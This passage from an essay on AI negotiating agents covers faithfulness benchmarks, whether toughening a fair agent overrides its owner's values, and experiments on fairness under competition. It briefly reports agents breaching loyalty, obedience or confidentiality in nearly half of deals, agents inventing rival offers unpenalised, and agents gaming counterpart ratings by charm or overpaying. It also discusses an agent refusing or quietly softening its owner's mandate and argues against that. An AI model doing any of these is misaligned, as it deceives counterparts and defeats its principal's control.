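Liu's main score, faithful success, requires the right outcome and no breach of loyalty, obedience or confidentiality. The models achieved it in 6% to 75% of scenarios. In 48% of the agreements they reached, they breached at least one of these duties. Ranking agents by deals closed would count all of those agreements as successes, a serious error that the benchmark corrects.

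None of the five measures records how the counterpart fared or felt. The closest is how often the counterpart walks away after repeated offers it could never accept. Each scenario ends in a single deal or an impasse, so an agent never faces the consequences of its conduct in a later negotiation. Liu's definition of candour covers false claims made on the principal's behalf, and Liu has written a procedure for detecting lies to the counterpart, but did not use it in the published results. An agent that invents a rival offer would therefore not score lower for lying.

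That omission does little harm when the counterpart is a refund desk the customer will never contact again. But the scenarios also include landlords, recruiters, clients and roommates, with whom the principal may have to live or work for years. A tenant's agent that escalates a dispute with an unhelpful landlord gets credit for diligence, regardless of what happens to the tenancy afterwards.

*AgenticPay* (Liu, Gu and Song, 2026) does give some weight to how the other side fares. Its benchmark has more than 110 buying and selling tasks, and it scores whether the agents reach a deal, how they divide the surplus and how quickly they finish. Part of the overall score is 4 × r_b × r_s, where r_b and r_s are the buyer's and seller's shares of the surplus. An even split gives 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1. The 12-to-28 split in the website example gives 4 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.84, so even a deal that unequal loses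 only 16% of that part of the score.

Buyers and sellers also have separate scores, which rise with that party's own share. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest overall score, 86.9 compared with 81.7 for GPT-5.2, but GPT-5.2 had the higher seller's score, 81.1 compared with 76.1. A firm choosing between the two by the seller's score would pick GPT-5.2 as its selling agent, even though it did less well on the overall score, which rewards balance. None of these scores covers what happens after the deal.

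The MIT competition scored the impression agents left on their counterparts, so benchmark designers can include a relationship measure. But those counterparts were also language models, and their answers may not predict whether a human supplier would return.

### What a report on relationships could contain

A firm could put evidence of goodwill next to the savings figures. The most direct evidence is repeat trade, such as the share of suppliers who quote again when invited. This takes months to collect, and some suppliers return only because they have no other customers. An agent tuned to raise that share could do so by overpaying. Splitting one large order into several small ones would also make a supplier appear more loyal.

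Disputes arrive sooner, so a firm could count late deliveries, contested invoices and requests to reopen the terms. But if the count affected a purchasing manager's bonus, the manager could lower the count by ignoring poor work or leaving complaints unrecorded. The count can also fall when a supplier gives up on the relationship and leaves without arguing.

Counterpart ratings are quicker still, and the Subjective Value Inventory provides ready-made questions. But when Curhan and colleagues developed it, people's feelings about the relationship correlated strongly with their feelings about the terms (r = 0.72). A supplier may therefore give a high rating to a shop that paid too much, and an agent tuned for ratings could spend its principal's money to raise them. It could also raise them through charm, as "Therapist 2.0" did in the MIT competition. A supplier who hopes for another job may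 also hide a grievance.

Holmstrom and Milgrom describe how people can manipulate a measure once it affects their rewards. In 1989, a teacher in South Carolina was caught giving her pupils answers to the state tests to improve her performance rating. Several imperfect measures are harder to manipulate together than one alone. For example, an agent that overpays gets higher ratings and more repeat trade, but a firm can detect the overpayment by comparing the price with rival quotes.

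The owner only needs to know whether goodwill is worth more than the 4 that toughness adds against a tough supplier, not that it is worth exactly 10. If a future job earns 20, goodwill passes that test when fair treatment raises the chance that a supplier returns by more than 20 percentage points. To detect a rise from 50% to 70% reliably, a firm would have to split roughly 180 suppliers at random, dealing fairly with half and bargaining hard with the other half. A large purchasing department could run that trial, but a shop that rebuilds its website every few years would have to rely on judgment.

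## Does making a fair agent tougher reveal its user's values or override them?

A shop owner who toughens an agent because of an incomplete savings report has probably made a bad business decision, but hasn't necessarily acted against their own values, since someone with perfect records might have wanted the tougher agent too. The owner who gained only 12, for example, replaced "agree on something fair" with "open at 65 and give ground slowly". Economists and philosophers disagree about which instruction is the better guide to what that owner wants.

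### The case for trusting the later choice

Economists used to explain purchases by the utility, or satisfaction, that people got from goods, although nobody could observe it. In 1938, the economist Paul Samuelson complained that even the most modern analysis still showed "vestigial traces of the utility concept", and proposed starting from what people buy. If a shopper buys apples when pears cost no more, the purchase reveals a preference for apples. This approach, known as revealed preference, works only if the shopper is consistent and doesn't buy pears when the same choice comes up again.

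On this view, the owner's first mandate is weak evidence of what the owner values, because it cost nothing to write "agree on something fair" before any supplier had bargained hard. The owner wrote the second mandate after seeing what fairness cost, with real money at stake. Economists often reason this way about experiments. When Fehr and Schmidt fitted their fairness formula to games that people had played several times, they used the choices from the final round wherever they could, because people need practice to understand the game.

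Some evidence also suggests that people's choices record their preferences better than written instructions do. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, had 267 people choose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then write a prompt telling an AI agent how to choose for them. An agent given a person's past choices correctly predicted 74% of their choices in new lotteries, while an agent given only the prompt predicted 71%. Two past choices were enough to match the prompt's accuracy. But the gap is small, and choosing a lottery doesn't affect anyone else's share. Ellis and Huang also assumed that people's later choices were the correct answers, and that assumption is in dispute here.

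A defender of this view only has to claim that when a person's words conflict with choices that involve giving something up, we should trust the choices. The defender doesn't have to claim that values are nothing more than choices, and Samuelson himself probably didn't think so. *Not a behaviorist*, a study of his early work, argues that he soon came to accept utility as a way of ranking options.

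The argument's weak point is its assumption that the user never cared about fairness. *Social Preferences* (Fehr and Charness, 2025) reviews laboratory and field evidence and concludes that a large majority of people care to some extent about how others fare or are treated. People's offers in the impunity game, where fear of refusal played no part, also support this conclusion. So a wish for fairness is usually sincere, although it may be too weak to last once the user sees how much money it costs.

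### Why a choice may not speak for the person

Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, attacked the assumption that people pursue their own interest in everything they do. He argued that a choice may be "a compromise among a variety of considerations" (quoted in *Amartya Sen's commitments*, 2012), with the person's own welfare only one of them. He gave special importance to commitment, acting on a principle even when one expects to be worse off for it. For example, a business owner might refuse to drive a hard bargain with a struggling supplier, even though refusing reduces the owner's profit margin and brings no satisfaction.

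An owner who toughens the agent when the rent is due may be making a compromise of this kind. The new mandate shows how the owner balanced fairness against staying in business that month, but not that the owner now thinks squeezing suppliers is acceptable.

But the same argument applies to the first mandate, which the owner may have written partly to look decent. And if no choice could ever be evidence that someone lacks a value they profess, saying that they hold it would mean very little. So anyone who thinks the tougher mandate doesn't reflect the owner's values has to say what the owner would choose under better conditions, and what those conditions are.

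The philosopher Harry Frankfurt suggested a different way people can act against themselves. As Sider summarises his view in *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*, a first-order desire is a desire to do something, and a second-order desire is a desire to have a certain first-order desire. A person's will is the desire that moves them to act. In Frankfurt's 1971 article on free will, one kind of addict takes the drug while wishing the craving did not move them to take it.

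An owner who has just gained 12 when they hoped for 20 may want to beat the next supplier and be ashamed of wanting it. If they toughen the agent in that mood, they act on a desire they would rather not act on. Another owner may never have cared whether fairness or money motivated them. Frankfurt calls someone with no such second-order wishes a "wanton". A tougher mandate can't override this owner's second-order wishes because they have none.

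However, second-order wishes don't always favor the gentler mandate, because the owner may want both to be a decent person to trade with and not to be a pushover. The philosopher Scanlon points out that Frankfurt's later articles turned to conflicts between second-order wishes, and to which wishes a person identifies with wholeheartedly. Anger doesn't settle the matter either, because an owner who is angry about getting 12 out of 40 may be angry that the split was unfair. And wishing to be a fair-minded person takes as little effort as writing "agree on something fair", so the wish may be weak evidence of what the owner values.

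### When the owner's choices conflict

We can respect people's choices without assuming the latest one is right. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, say, roughly, that a person unambiguously chooses x over y if they never choose y when x is available. If the person sometimes chooses x and sometimes y, their choices don't settle which is better for them, and Bernheim and Rangel accept the ambiguity.

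Two choices conflict, though, only if the person faced the same options both times. For Bernheim and Rangel, the options depend on the information available to the person, but not on surrounding conditions, such as the timing or presentation of the choice, that can affect behavior without making either option better. An owner who has since learned that most suppliers bargain hard faces different options, so the two mandates don't conflict. They do conflict if the owner knew this from the start and only their mood has changed, and in that case neither mandate automatically takes priority.

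Bernheim and Rangel would also set aside choices that people make when they misunderstand their options. For example, when American visitors to Britain look only to the left before stepping into the road, their choice doesn't show that they wanted to be hit by a car. The owner with the savings report may also misunderstand the options. They think the fair agent is worth 12 and the tougher one 16, but the fair agent may be worth 22 once they count the supplier's goodwill. If the owner would have kept the fair agent after seeing the full figures, switching was a mistake by Bernheim and Rangel's definition.

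That definition covers only errors about what the options are, not unwise choices between options a person understands. An owner who knows all the figures and toughens the agent in anger has not made a mistake in this sense, unless the anger also distorts their beliefs, for example by making them think that every supplier is ruthless. Toughening the agent under competitive pressure isn't a mistake either, because a choice between two unattractive options is still a choice. The first mandate can also be a mistake, if the owner wrote it believing that suppliers would always return fair treatment.

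### A tougher agent with the same values

Fehr and Schmidt's formula shows that the two mandates can both represent the owner accurately, though both sides of this dispute tend to assume that one must be wrong. For example, an owner might have α = 0.5, which means they dislike being behind, and β = 0.6, which means they dislike being ahead enough to prefer an even split to taking more. The table gives this owner's utility for each combination in the website example.

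| Shop's agent | Supplier's agent is fair | Supplier's agent is tough |
|---|---|---|
| Fair | 20 | 12 − 0.5 × 16 = 4 |
| Tough | 28 − 0.6 × 16 = 18.4 | 16 |

This owner wants an agent that is fair with fair suppliers and tough with tough ones. If the owner expects fair suppliers and then meets a tough one, they will change the mandate even though their values have stayed the same.

Selfish and fair-minded owners both prefer toughness against a tough supplier, so that preference tells us almost nothing about how much an owner cares about fairness. To learn that, we have to watch what the owner does with a fair supplier, where the two types would choose differently. Fehr and Schmidt show that in some competitive settings, a single selfish player can lead many strongly fair-minded players to behave as if they were selfish.

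But the mandate "open at 65 and give ground slowly" applies to every supplier. When the tough agent meets a fair one, the result is worth 18.4 instead of 20 by the owner's own values. That loss is small, though the supplier loses 8. A blanket switch therefore goes against the owner's values in every negotiation with a fair supplier, and the savings report shows each one as a gain of 8.

Yet the owner might knowingly switch to a tough agent for all suppliers if the agent can bargain in only one way. Suppose 80% of suppliers are fair. A fair agent is worth an average of 16.8 (0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 4), and a tough one is worth 17.9 (0.8 × 18.4 + 0.2 × 16). The fair agent is better only if more than about 88% of suppliers are fair. The owner would prefer a conditionally fair agent, which deals fairly with fair suppliers and bargains hard with tough ones. That agent would be worth 19.2 if it could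 always tell them apart. So a fair-minded owner may use a tough agent with everyone only because the agent can't tell fair suppliers from tough ones.

It is uncertain how many people have values like these. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is never larger than α, which rules out this owner. Raising α to 0.6 satisfies the assumption and changes only one entry in the table, from 4 to 2.4. The assumption also fits the data less well than they expected. Nunnari and Pozzi's *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (2022) collected estimates from 40 articles. People minded being behind more than being ahead in only about 40% of the 140 pairs of estimates.

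The value of β matters more, because the owner wants to be fair to a fair supplier only if β is above 0.5. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that about 40% of people had a β of 0.6, to match the share of people who proposed an even split in ultimatum games. Nunnari and Pozzi's average estimate is only 0.331. Taking 28 from a fair supplier gives an owner with that β a utility of 22.7, which is above 20, so a blanket switch wouldn't go against their preferences about money. But the estimates vary widely between people and between experimental tasks, so the average is a poor estimate of any one owner's β.

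The formula also misses intermediate preferences. In the dictator game, where one player alone decides how to share some money, it predicts that people will give either nothing or exactly half. Fehr and Schmidt acknowledge that in one experiment, 60% of players gave something in between. An owner with similar preferences might be comfortable taking 23 of the 40 from a fair supplier but not 28, so they would want their agent made tougher only up to a point.

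### Four explanations for the same change

An owner who toughens a fair agent may never have held a firm view about fairness, even if they were sincere in asking for it. According to *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), people facing a new situation rarely have ready-made preferences, and they form them by reflecting on it. The owner may have written "agree on something fair" because it sounded right, and considered how much they valued fairness only after losing money. In that case, the tougher mandate doesn't override an existing preference.

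The owner may instead have held a conditional value and applied it correctly, as in the calculation above. They always wanted to split evenly with people who would do the same, but their four-word mandate left out that condition. The new mandate is right for tough suppliers, and its only fault is that it also applies to fair ones.

Another owner may be firmly committed to fair dealing but give it up through error or pressure. The owner may have trusted the incomplete savings report, feared the shop would close, or had a business partner who demanded lower costs. The worry that competition overrides people's values is about owners like this.

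Finally, the value itself may have changed. Bowles (1998), in *Endogenous Preferences*, reviewed evidence that markets and other economic institutions shape people's tastes and values. Economists call preferences formed this way endogenous. The idea was once unusual, but Kranton (2017), in *The Devil is in the Details*, thinks that most of the profession now accepts it. After a year of watching a tough agent win, the owner may see suppliers as opponents and no longer think they deserve an even split. The tougher mandate then expresses what the owner values now. Whether that is a loss depends on how the change happened. The owner may have learned something true about the trade, or may just have got used to treating people badly.

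People can easily mistake the effect of changed circumstances for a change in values. Stringhi (2026), in *Guilt and Fairness*, studied a game in which one player decides whether to trust another, who then decides whether to share. When the trusting player began with twice as much money, sharing fell from 44.1% to 20.3%, as the theory of inequality aversion predicted. The new starting point made sharing less attractive to people who dislike being behind, so the drop could happen without any change in their values.

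In the experiment by Mell and colleagues, people's willingness to let an agent deceive depended on which kind of bargainer they had met. Any of these explanations could account for that result.

### Questions that could separate them

Four questions could help to tell the explanations apart. The table shows how each owner would probably answer.

| What explains the change | Would they return to fairness if counterparts were fair? | Would they reverse it after seeing the relationship costs? | Facing tough counterparts, would they pay to bind both sides to fairness? | Would they endorse the change a week later? |
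|---|---|---|---|---|
| The value was never firm | No | Only if fairness pays | Yes | Yes |
| A conditional value, correctly applied | Yes | Only if the costs are large enough | Yes | Yes, for tough counterparts |
| A firm value, given up through error or pressure | Yes | Yes, if the cause was this error | Yes | No, or only with regret |
| The value has changed | No | Only if fairness pays | Yes | Yes |

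An owner who never firmly valued fairness gives the same answers as one whose values have changed, because both now want the same things. Only a record from before the change, such as the owner's choices among sample deals, can distinguish them. In some of those deals, fairness would have to cost the owner money. Two choices were enough for lotteries, but nobody has shown that two would be enough here.

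The most useful test is whether the owner would return to fair dealing with fair counterparts. People can easily say yes to a hypothetical question, so the owner should set the agent's mandate for a real negotiation with a supplier whose agent is known to split evenly. The deal should also be private and unlikely to lead to more business, so that repeat trade and reputation can't explain the choice. Even if the owner chooses fair dealing, we can't tell whether they had toughened the agent as a sensible response to tough suppliers or given in to pressure.

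If an owner reverses the change after seeing the relationship costs, the change rested on a misunderstanding. The reversal doesn't show that the owner values fairness, because an owner who cares only about profit would reverse it too. Telling these two kinds of owner apart requires a case where fairness still costs money after everything is counted. For example, if a fair supplier's goodwill is worth only 5, fair dealing brings in 25 and toughness 28. An owner who chooses fairness there wants more than profit. An owner who keeps the tough agent may have accepted the costs, or may not believe the estimate, which is usually rough.

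An owner's willingness to pay to bind both sides is usually not good evidence of a wish for fairness. A purely selfish owner would pay up to 4 to replace two tough agents (16 each) with two fair ones (20 each). The fair-minded owner in the calculation would pay the same if the supplier paid an equal fee, but only about 2.67 if the supplier paid nothing, because paying alone would leave the owner behind. Willingness to pay shows that the owner is tough because the other side is tough and would like a way out, as we would expect from someone acting under pressure. To test whether owners value fairness itself, we would have to ask one whose tough agent is already taking 28 from a fair supplier. A selfish owner would refuse to be bound because they would lose 8, while the fair-minded owner would agree.

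Waiting a week helps rule out passing anger. The owner should choose between the two mandates afresh, rather than say whether to keep the current one, because people often leave settings alone. But a calm answer isn't necessarily the truer one. Bernheim and Rangel discuss people who choose one thing in advance and the opposite in the moment. Some would trust the advance choice because it is free of temptation, and others would trust the choice in the moment because the person then feels what is at stake. Asking the person which choice they prefer doesn't resolve this, because their answer is another choice, made at another moment, and needs its own defense.

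Endorsement a week later also doesn't show whether a change of values was healthy. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) defines reflective endorsement as how much a person still supports what happened, judged by the preferences they have at the end. It notes that the result depends on when the person is asked, and that one could instead require endorsement over a longer period. Neither version helps much when the process has changed the preferences used to judge it. If a year of hard bargaining has worn away an owner's sense of fairness, that loss will lead the owner to endorse the tough agent.

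### Is it paternalistic to question the latest instruction?

One objection is that the owner is an adult running their own business. People change their minds after losing money, and a software provider that asks whether they really mean it treats them like children. The provider may also have its own reasons to prefer a gentle agent, especially if the suppliers are its customers too. Agency law also requires an agent to obey its principal.

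The objection is right about an agent that refuses the new mandate or quietly softens it. Bernheim and Rangel, who want to base judgments about welfare on people's own choices, allow others to substitute their judgment only in extreme cases, such as dementia, severe brain injury or early childhood. An annoyed shop owner's situation is not comparable to these. None of the four questions is reliable enough to justify disobeying someone who has clearly said what they want.

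An agent that only asks or informs its owner is a different case. Suppose the owner writes "open at 65 and give ground slowly", and the agent asks whether to do the same with suppliers who open with a fair offer. The owner can still say yes. But if their values are like those in the calculation, the question gives them a chance to get 20 instead of 18.4 from fair suppliers. A good human broker would ask the same question and mention that a supplier might not come back.

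Asking the owner can also become manipulative. A screen that shows the cost of lost goodwill but not the savings would push the owner towards fairness, just as the savings report pushes them towards toughness. An agent that asks again after every change may get the answer it was designed to get because the owner is tired of being asked. The agent should ask once, show both sets of figures and follow the answer.

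The agent has to act, and its owner's latest instruction is the sensible one to follow because the owner can easily change it again. But this rule only settles who decides, so a researcher can conclude that a new instruction goes against the owner's values without wanting anyone to disobey it. In a firm, it may be unclear whose instruction counts. If a purchasing manager toughens the agent to earn a bonus, directors who disagree can reverse the change without being paternalistic, because the agent bargains for the firm and not for the manager.

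The supplier also has interests. A rule that stops agents from lying to suppliers would limit what the owner can ask for, but it wouldn't be paternalistic, because its purpose is to protect the suppliers. Such a rule has to be justified by what people owe those they bargain with, whether or not the owner secretly wants an honest agent.

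## In which markets does fair dealing survive competition?

In the website example, either side can refuse an unfair split and leave both with nothing. That threat disappears when several designers want the job, because one who refuses a low price loses the job to another. A designer who cares a lot about fairness may then bid exactly as a selfish one would.

### Three suppliers bid for one job

Fehr and Schmidt analyze a game in which several proposers each offer a share of a surplus to one responder, who takes the best offer or refuses it. If the proposers are selfish, a rival will slightly beat any offer that leaves a profit, so the responder ends up with the whole surplus. They prove that the outcome is the same however strongly the proposers dislike inequality.

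To see why, suppose the shop can choose between three suppliers, each with costs of 60. The shop and the supplier it chooses share a surplus of 40, and the other two suppliers get nothing. Fehr and Schmidt's formula for more than two people averages the gaps between one person and each of the others, so each supplier compares itself with the shop and both rivals. Every supplier has α = 1 and β = 0.6, which means it strongly dislikes both having less than others and having more.

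If all three bid the fair price of 80, the shop picks one at random. The winner and the shop gain 20 each, and the utilities are:

- winner: 20 − 0.6 × (20 + 20) / 3 = 12
- loser: 0 − 1 × (20 + 20) / 3 = −13.33

With one chance in three of winning, each supplier has an expected utility of −4.89. A supplier that bids 79 instead is certain to win. It gains 19 and the shop gains 21, which gives the supplier a utility of 10.73. Undercutting by 1 therefore raises its expected utility by more than 15. A selfish supplier would gain only 12.33 by doing the same. The fair-minded supplier has the stronger reason to undercut because, if it loses, it misses out on the job and also ends up behind two other people.

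The same reasoning applies at every lower price. Losing always has a utility of −13.33, because the gains of the shop and the winner always add up to 40. Winning with a profit of x is better than losing by about 1.27x, so undercutting is worthwhile as long as any profit remains. The price falls to 60 and the shop gets all 40. Every supplier would prefer that nobody did the job, which has a utility of zero, but no supplier can prevent the job alone, because the shop would buy from one of the others.

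Suppliers are no safer if the shop names a price and they can only accept or refuse. Fehr and Schmidt calculate the largest share that a group of equally fair-minded suppliers could hold out for:

α / ((1 − β)(n − 1) + 2α + β)

Here n counts everyone, including the shop. A lone supplier with α = 1 and β = 0.6 can hold out for a third of the surplus, or 13.33. Five such suppliers can hold out for only 8.70, and only if each expects the others to refuse anything less. If one of them doesn't mind getting less than others (α = 0), the shop can offer almost nothing. Fehr and Schmidt assume that 30% of people have α = 0, in which case a group of five has an 83% chance of including at least one.

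The formula suggests that competition among suppliers also weakens the protection they get from a fair-minded shop owner. An owner facing one supplier offers an even split if β is above 1/2. With two suppliers, β has to be above 2/3, and with five, above 5/6. The threshold rises because giving money to the winner narrows the owner's lead over the winner by twice the amount given, but narrows the lead over each loser by only that amount. This assumes that owners compare themselves with losing bidders, which makes sense for subjects in a laboratory, but a shop owner may never think about the designers who didn't get the job. An owner who compares only with the winner offers an even split if β is above 1/2, however many suppliers compete.

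### What one extra competitor does

*Bargaining and Market Behavior in Jerusalem, Ljubljana, Pittsburgh, and Tokyo* (Roth, Prasnikar and colleagues, 1991) reports experiments on two-person bargaining and on a market, both run in four countries. In the market, nine proposers competed for one responder. According to Fehr and Schmidt, after five or six rounds the responder was getting practically the whole surplus in every country.

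In the two-person games, by contrast, Roth and colleagues found that agreements did not settle at the outcome predicted for selfish players, that players often failed to agree, and that results differed between countries. Responders in Slovenia and the United States refused offers more often than those in Japan and Israel. Whatever caused these differences, they did not affect what people earned in the market.

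In *Fairness, Errors and the Power of Competition*, Fischbacher, Fong and Fehr (2008) tested how much difference a single rival makes. 238 students in Zurich each played one of four versions of the ultimatum game, dividing 100 units in each of 20 rounds with changing partners. The table shows the average share the responder received when their deal went through.

| Version | All 20 rounds | Final round |
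|---|---|---|
| One proposer, one responder | 42.7 | 41.1 |
| One proposer, two responders | 25.5 | 18.8 |
| One proposer, five responders | 16.2 | 13.8 |
| Two proposers, one responder | 70.3 | 77.8 |

Adding one rival cut the responder's final share by more than half, and adding three more cut it by only another five units. If the surplus of 40 in the website example were split in the same proportions, a supplier who can only accept or refuse would get about 16.40 with no rivals, 7.50 with one and 5.50 with four.

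Without competition, a proposer who cared only about money did best by offering an even split, because responders refused so many low offers. With five responders competing, the most profitable offer was 5 out of 100, and a third of all offers were for that amount. So a selfish principal had good reason to look fair only when there was no competition.

The two competing proposers still kept about 22 units in the final round, although theory predicts they would keep almost nothing. Fischbacher and colleagues attribute this to mistakes rather than to fairness surviving mild competition. If the responder sometimes picks the worse offer and the rival often offers less than the maximum, a proposer doesn't need to offer the maximum. A model that combines fairness preferences with such errors predicted the average offers in all four versions well.

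The stakes were small, about 1.20 Swiss francs per player per round. The experiment also removed most of what makes fairness profitable outside a laboratory. Players were anonymous and met new partners each round, so they couldn't build a reputation, and nothing was left to decide once an offer was accepted. *Gift Exchange and Reciprocity* (1998) notes that other experimental markets also reach the competitive price within a few rounds, even when that price gives one side all the gains.

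### Do people's values change, or only their bids?

Fischbacher and colleagues asked responders whether they expected their rivals to accept each offer. These expectations were the main reason behaviour differed between versions of the game. Responders were more likely to refuse a low offer if they thought every rival would refuse it too, because only then would refusing prevent the unfair split. Selfish people wouldn't base their decision on what they expected rivals to do, so many participants seem to have still disliked unfair splits but stopped acting on that dislike when refusing wouldn't prevent one.

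The proposers' risk also fell for a purely statistical reason. If half of all responders would refuse an offer, it fails half the time with one responder but only about 3% of the time with five. Competition can therefore lower offers even if responders' standards stay the same. But the responders also changed what they accepted. All responders refused offers below 10 when they had no rival, but only 50% to 78% did when they had one or more.

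A designer whose agent bids 62 in a crowded market may still care about fair division. Telling the agent to hold out for 80 would lose the designer the job without reducing the shop's share.

Competition might also make people behave worse towards third parties. In *Morals and Markets*, Falk and Szech (2013) let people earn money by agreeing to have a laboratory mouse killed. When people decided alone, 46% accepted 10 euros. In a market where a buyer and a seller had to agree, 72% of sellers accepted 10 euros or less. Critics, including Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir, point out that the traders had ten rounds in which to agree, while people deciding alone chose only once. Some of the difference could therefore come from repeated temptation rather than from trading.

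Huber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and Moral Behavior*, randomly assigned about 18,000 people to 45 experiments that different research teams had designed to test how competition affects moral behavior. On average, competition made moral behavior slightly worse, by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. The effects varied more between designs than chance would explain, so a single experiment is a poor guide to what competition does to people's morals. These effects are far smaller than the changes in offers that Fischbacher and colleagues measured, which suggests that competition affects prices mostly by changing what people can achieve, and much less by making them callous.

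People may also judge the same price differently once there are rivals. *Delegating Responsibility to the Market* contrasts two views of whether competition makes terms fair. In surveys by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, many people thought it could be unfair to base terms on market conditions. Hart and Moore argue instead that competition is a fair procedure, because it gives a relatively objective measure of what each side brings to the deal. A shop owner who agrees with Hart and Moore could pay a designer 65 after an open round of bidding and believe they had kept to a mandate to "agree on something fair", though the designer might disagree.

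### When the losing side can hit back

The suppliers in the bidding example can't secure a fair split because none of them can take anything away from the shop. Fehr and Schmidt change the rules to show how much this matters. In their version, the responder may accept any offer, not just the best, and the chosen proposer can then withdraw, leaving everyone with nothing.

The change makes no difference to selfish bidders, because they would never give up a profit. But the supplier with α = 1 and β = 0.6 would withdraw at any price below about 70.50, because it would rather everyone got nothing than be so far behind the shop. The shop can't buy at 62 from such a supplier, so it may do better to accept 80. This is Fehr and Schmidt's prediction, not an experimental result. The outcome also depends on who is bidding, because a shop that can identify two selfish suppliers can make them compete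 and buy at close to 60.

Suppliers who resent a price usually have milder responses than withdrawing. A web designer can test less thoroughly or answer emails slowly, and few contracts could prevent it. Suppose the designer works carelessly at a price of 62, which costs the shop c, and carefully at the fair price of 80. The shop then gains 38 − c at 62 and 20 at 80, so paying the fair price is better for the shop whenever c is above 18, even if ten other designers would accept 62.

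Fehr and Schmidt use this argument to explain why fairness should matter more in labor markets than in most markets for goods. An employee can respond to a low wage by working less hard, while the buyer of a finished product can only accept or reject the offer. Fischbacher and colleagues cite three experiments in which workers could choose their effort after accepting a wage. Competition between workers had little effect on wages in these experiments, because employers still had a reason to pay well.

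In a public goods experiment by Fehr and Gächter, described by Fehr and Schmidt, the same people behaved in opposite ways depending on whether they could punish each other. Groups of four chose how much to pay into a common fund. Without punishment, most people contributed close to nothing by the final round. When members could pay to reduce one another's earnings, about 80% contributed everything they had. Most of the punishment came from contributors and targeted people who hadn't contributed.

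A savings report won't show this kind of retaliation by a supplier. Software for comparing bids encourages buyers to specify everything in advance, which leaves the supplier fewer ways to retaliate. Whether that helps or hurts the buyer depends on how much of the job's quality the specification captures.

### Partners who can recognize each other

Brown, Falk and Fehr (2004), in *Relational Contracts and the Nature of Market Interactions*, combined competition with lasting identities in laboratory markets that had more workers than jobs. They compared three versions. In one, contracts guaranteed the quality of the work. In another, workers chose the quality, and everyone kept the same identification number throughout, so employers could return to workers who had treated them well. In the third, workers also chose the quality, but the experimenters shuffled the numbers every round.

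When employers could recognize workers and contracts didn't fix quality, many pairs stayed together for a long time. Workers did good work, and employers shared more of the gains with them. Employers ended the relationship with workers who did poor work. When numbers were shuffled so that employers couldn't recognize workers, people mostly made one-off deals and quality was much lower. Lasting relationships were also possible but rare when contracts guaranteed quality, because traders had no need to look after a partner.

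Fair treatment survived competition from unemployed workers, who were available throughout, but only in relationships that either side could end. A selfish person could behave fairly to keep such a relationship going. The experiment is therefore better evidence that fairness can be profitable than that people value it for its own sake.

Being recognizable can also hurt people who bargain hard. Tinsley, O'Connor and Sullivan (2002), in *Tough Guys Finish Last*, found that negotiators did worse when their counterparts had heard that they were hard bargainers. The original payoff table suggests one reason. A supplier who expects a tough agent can send one too, which cuts the shop's gain from 28 to an average of 16.

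A record of past deals might change which offers are worth accepting. *Fairness and Deception in Human Interactions with Artificial Agents* (Cimpeanu and Stewart, 2023) models people who play ultimatum games and copy whoever earns more. This is a reasonable first approximation of principals who copy the mandates of successful competitors. Earlier work with this kind of model showed that if nobody knows what others have accepted, the population drifts towards offering and accepting nothing. If proposers can see a responder's past acceptances, the population moves towards fairer splits, because refusing a bad offer leads to better offers later.

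If later suppliers could see the deal, a shop whose agent accepts a gain of 12 would lose more than 8, because those suppliers would all offer 12 as well. A visible record of deals protects fairness here by giving people a selfish reason to refuse unfair offers.

Cimpeanu and Stewart then added a minority of artificial agents that rewarded fair behavior. When these agents made up about a tenth of each person's encounters, there were three possible outcomes, depending on where the population started. Everyone could become fairer, the agents could have no effect, or people could learn to make offers that satisfied the agents while their dealings with one another broke down. No humans took part, and the model makes strong assumptions, including that agents can infer what each person will accept. But it shows that fair behavior towards agents need not spread to people.

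### Does goodwill reach the person behind the agent?

A principal benefits from a relationship only if the counterpart connects the agent's conduct with the principal. De Melo and colleagues found that people offered less to an agent acting for another participant than to a human, so people seem to show less consideration for someone who bargains through an agent.

Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026), in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, looked at this more closely in an experiment at the University of Osaka. They divided 78 participants equally among three conditions, and each participant played ten rounds of bargaining over 100 points. The first player made an offer, the second could refuse and make a counteroffer, and the first could then make a final offer. Delay reduced the value of the points, so that after one refusal each point was worth only 0.6 to the first player and 0.4 to the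 second.

Some participants bargained with each other. Others bargained with GPT-5.4 and knew that nobody would receive its points. In the last condition, participants also bargained with GPT-5.4, but each had a 50% chance of being paid what an AI agent had earned against someone else, so points given to the AI could end up with another participant.

| Counterpart | Average opening offer by participants | Unfair opening offers accepted |
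|---|---|---|
| Another participant | 41.7 | 85.3% |
| AI, nobody gets its points | 38.2 | 86.0% |
| AI, a participant may get its points | 38.3 | 97.6% |

People offered the AI about 3.5 points less than they offered a human, and their average offer to the AI was the same whether or not a person might receive its points. That possibility did make them refuse fewer of the AI's offers. GPT-5.4 opened by offering 40 points in 253 of 260 rounds. Refusing that offer could never earn the participant more, because even all 100 points in the next stage would have been worth only 40. People still refused about one unfair offer in seven when nobody received the AI's points, compared with about one in forty when a person might receive them. In the latter case, no negotiation ended in impasse.

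Fu and colleagues suggest that refusing a machine's unfair offer is a harmless protest until it takes money from someone. If so, concern for the person behind the agent made people less likely to refuse an agent that asked for 60 points out of 100, but it didn't lead them to offer that agent more. A principal might therefore profit from telling counterparts that a real person depends on the result if its agent bargains hard, but might gain little if its agent bargains fairly.

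The effect on refusals may be less certain than it looks. Each condition had only 26 people, who each answered several offers, and the simplest statistical test treats those answers as independent. Participants also had to infer that the AI's points might go to someone else, because they were told only that their own payment might depend on an AI's earnings. Many said afterwards that this rule hadn't strongly affected their decisions. The beneficiary was also a fellow participant, who probably attracts more sympathy than a company would.

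Other studies that Fu and colleagues review have mixed results on how people treat offers from AI. Borthakur and co-authors found that people in a repeated ultimatum game refused disadvantageous offers from AI more often than similar offers from humans, a difference that did not appear overall in Osaka. Sondern and co-authors studied imagined job negotiations and found that people expected less trust and worse feelings when the other side was an AI, and that giving the AI a face didn't help.

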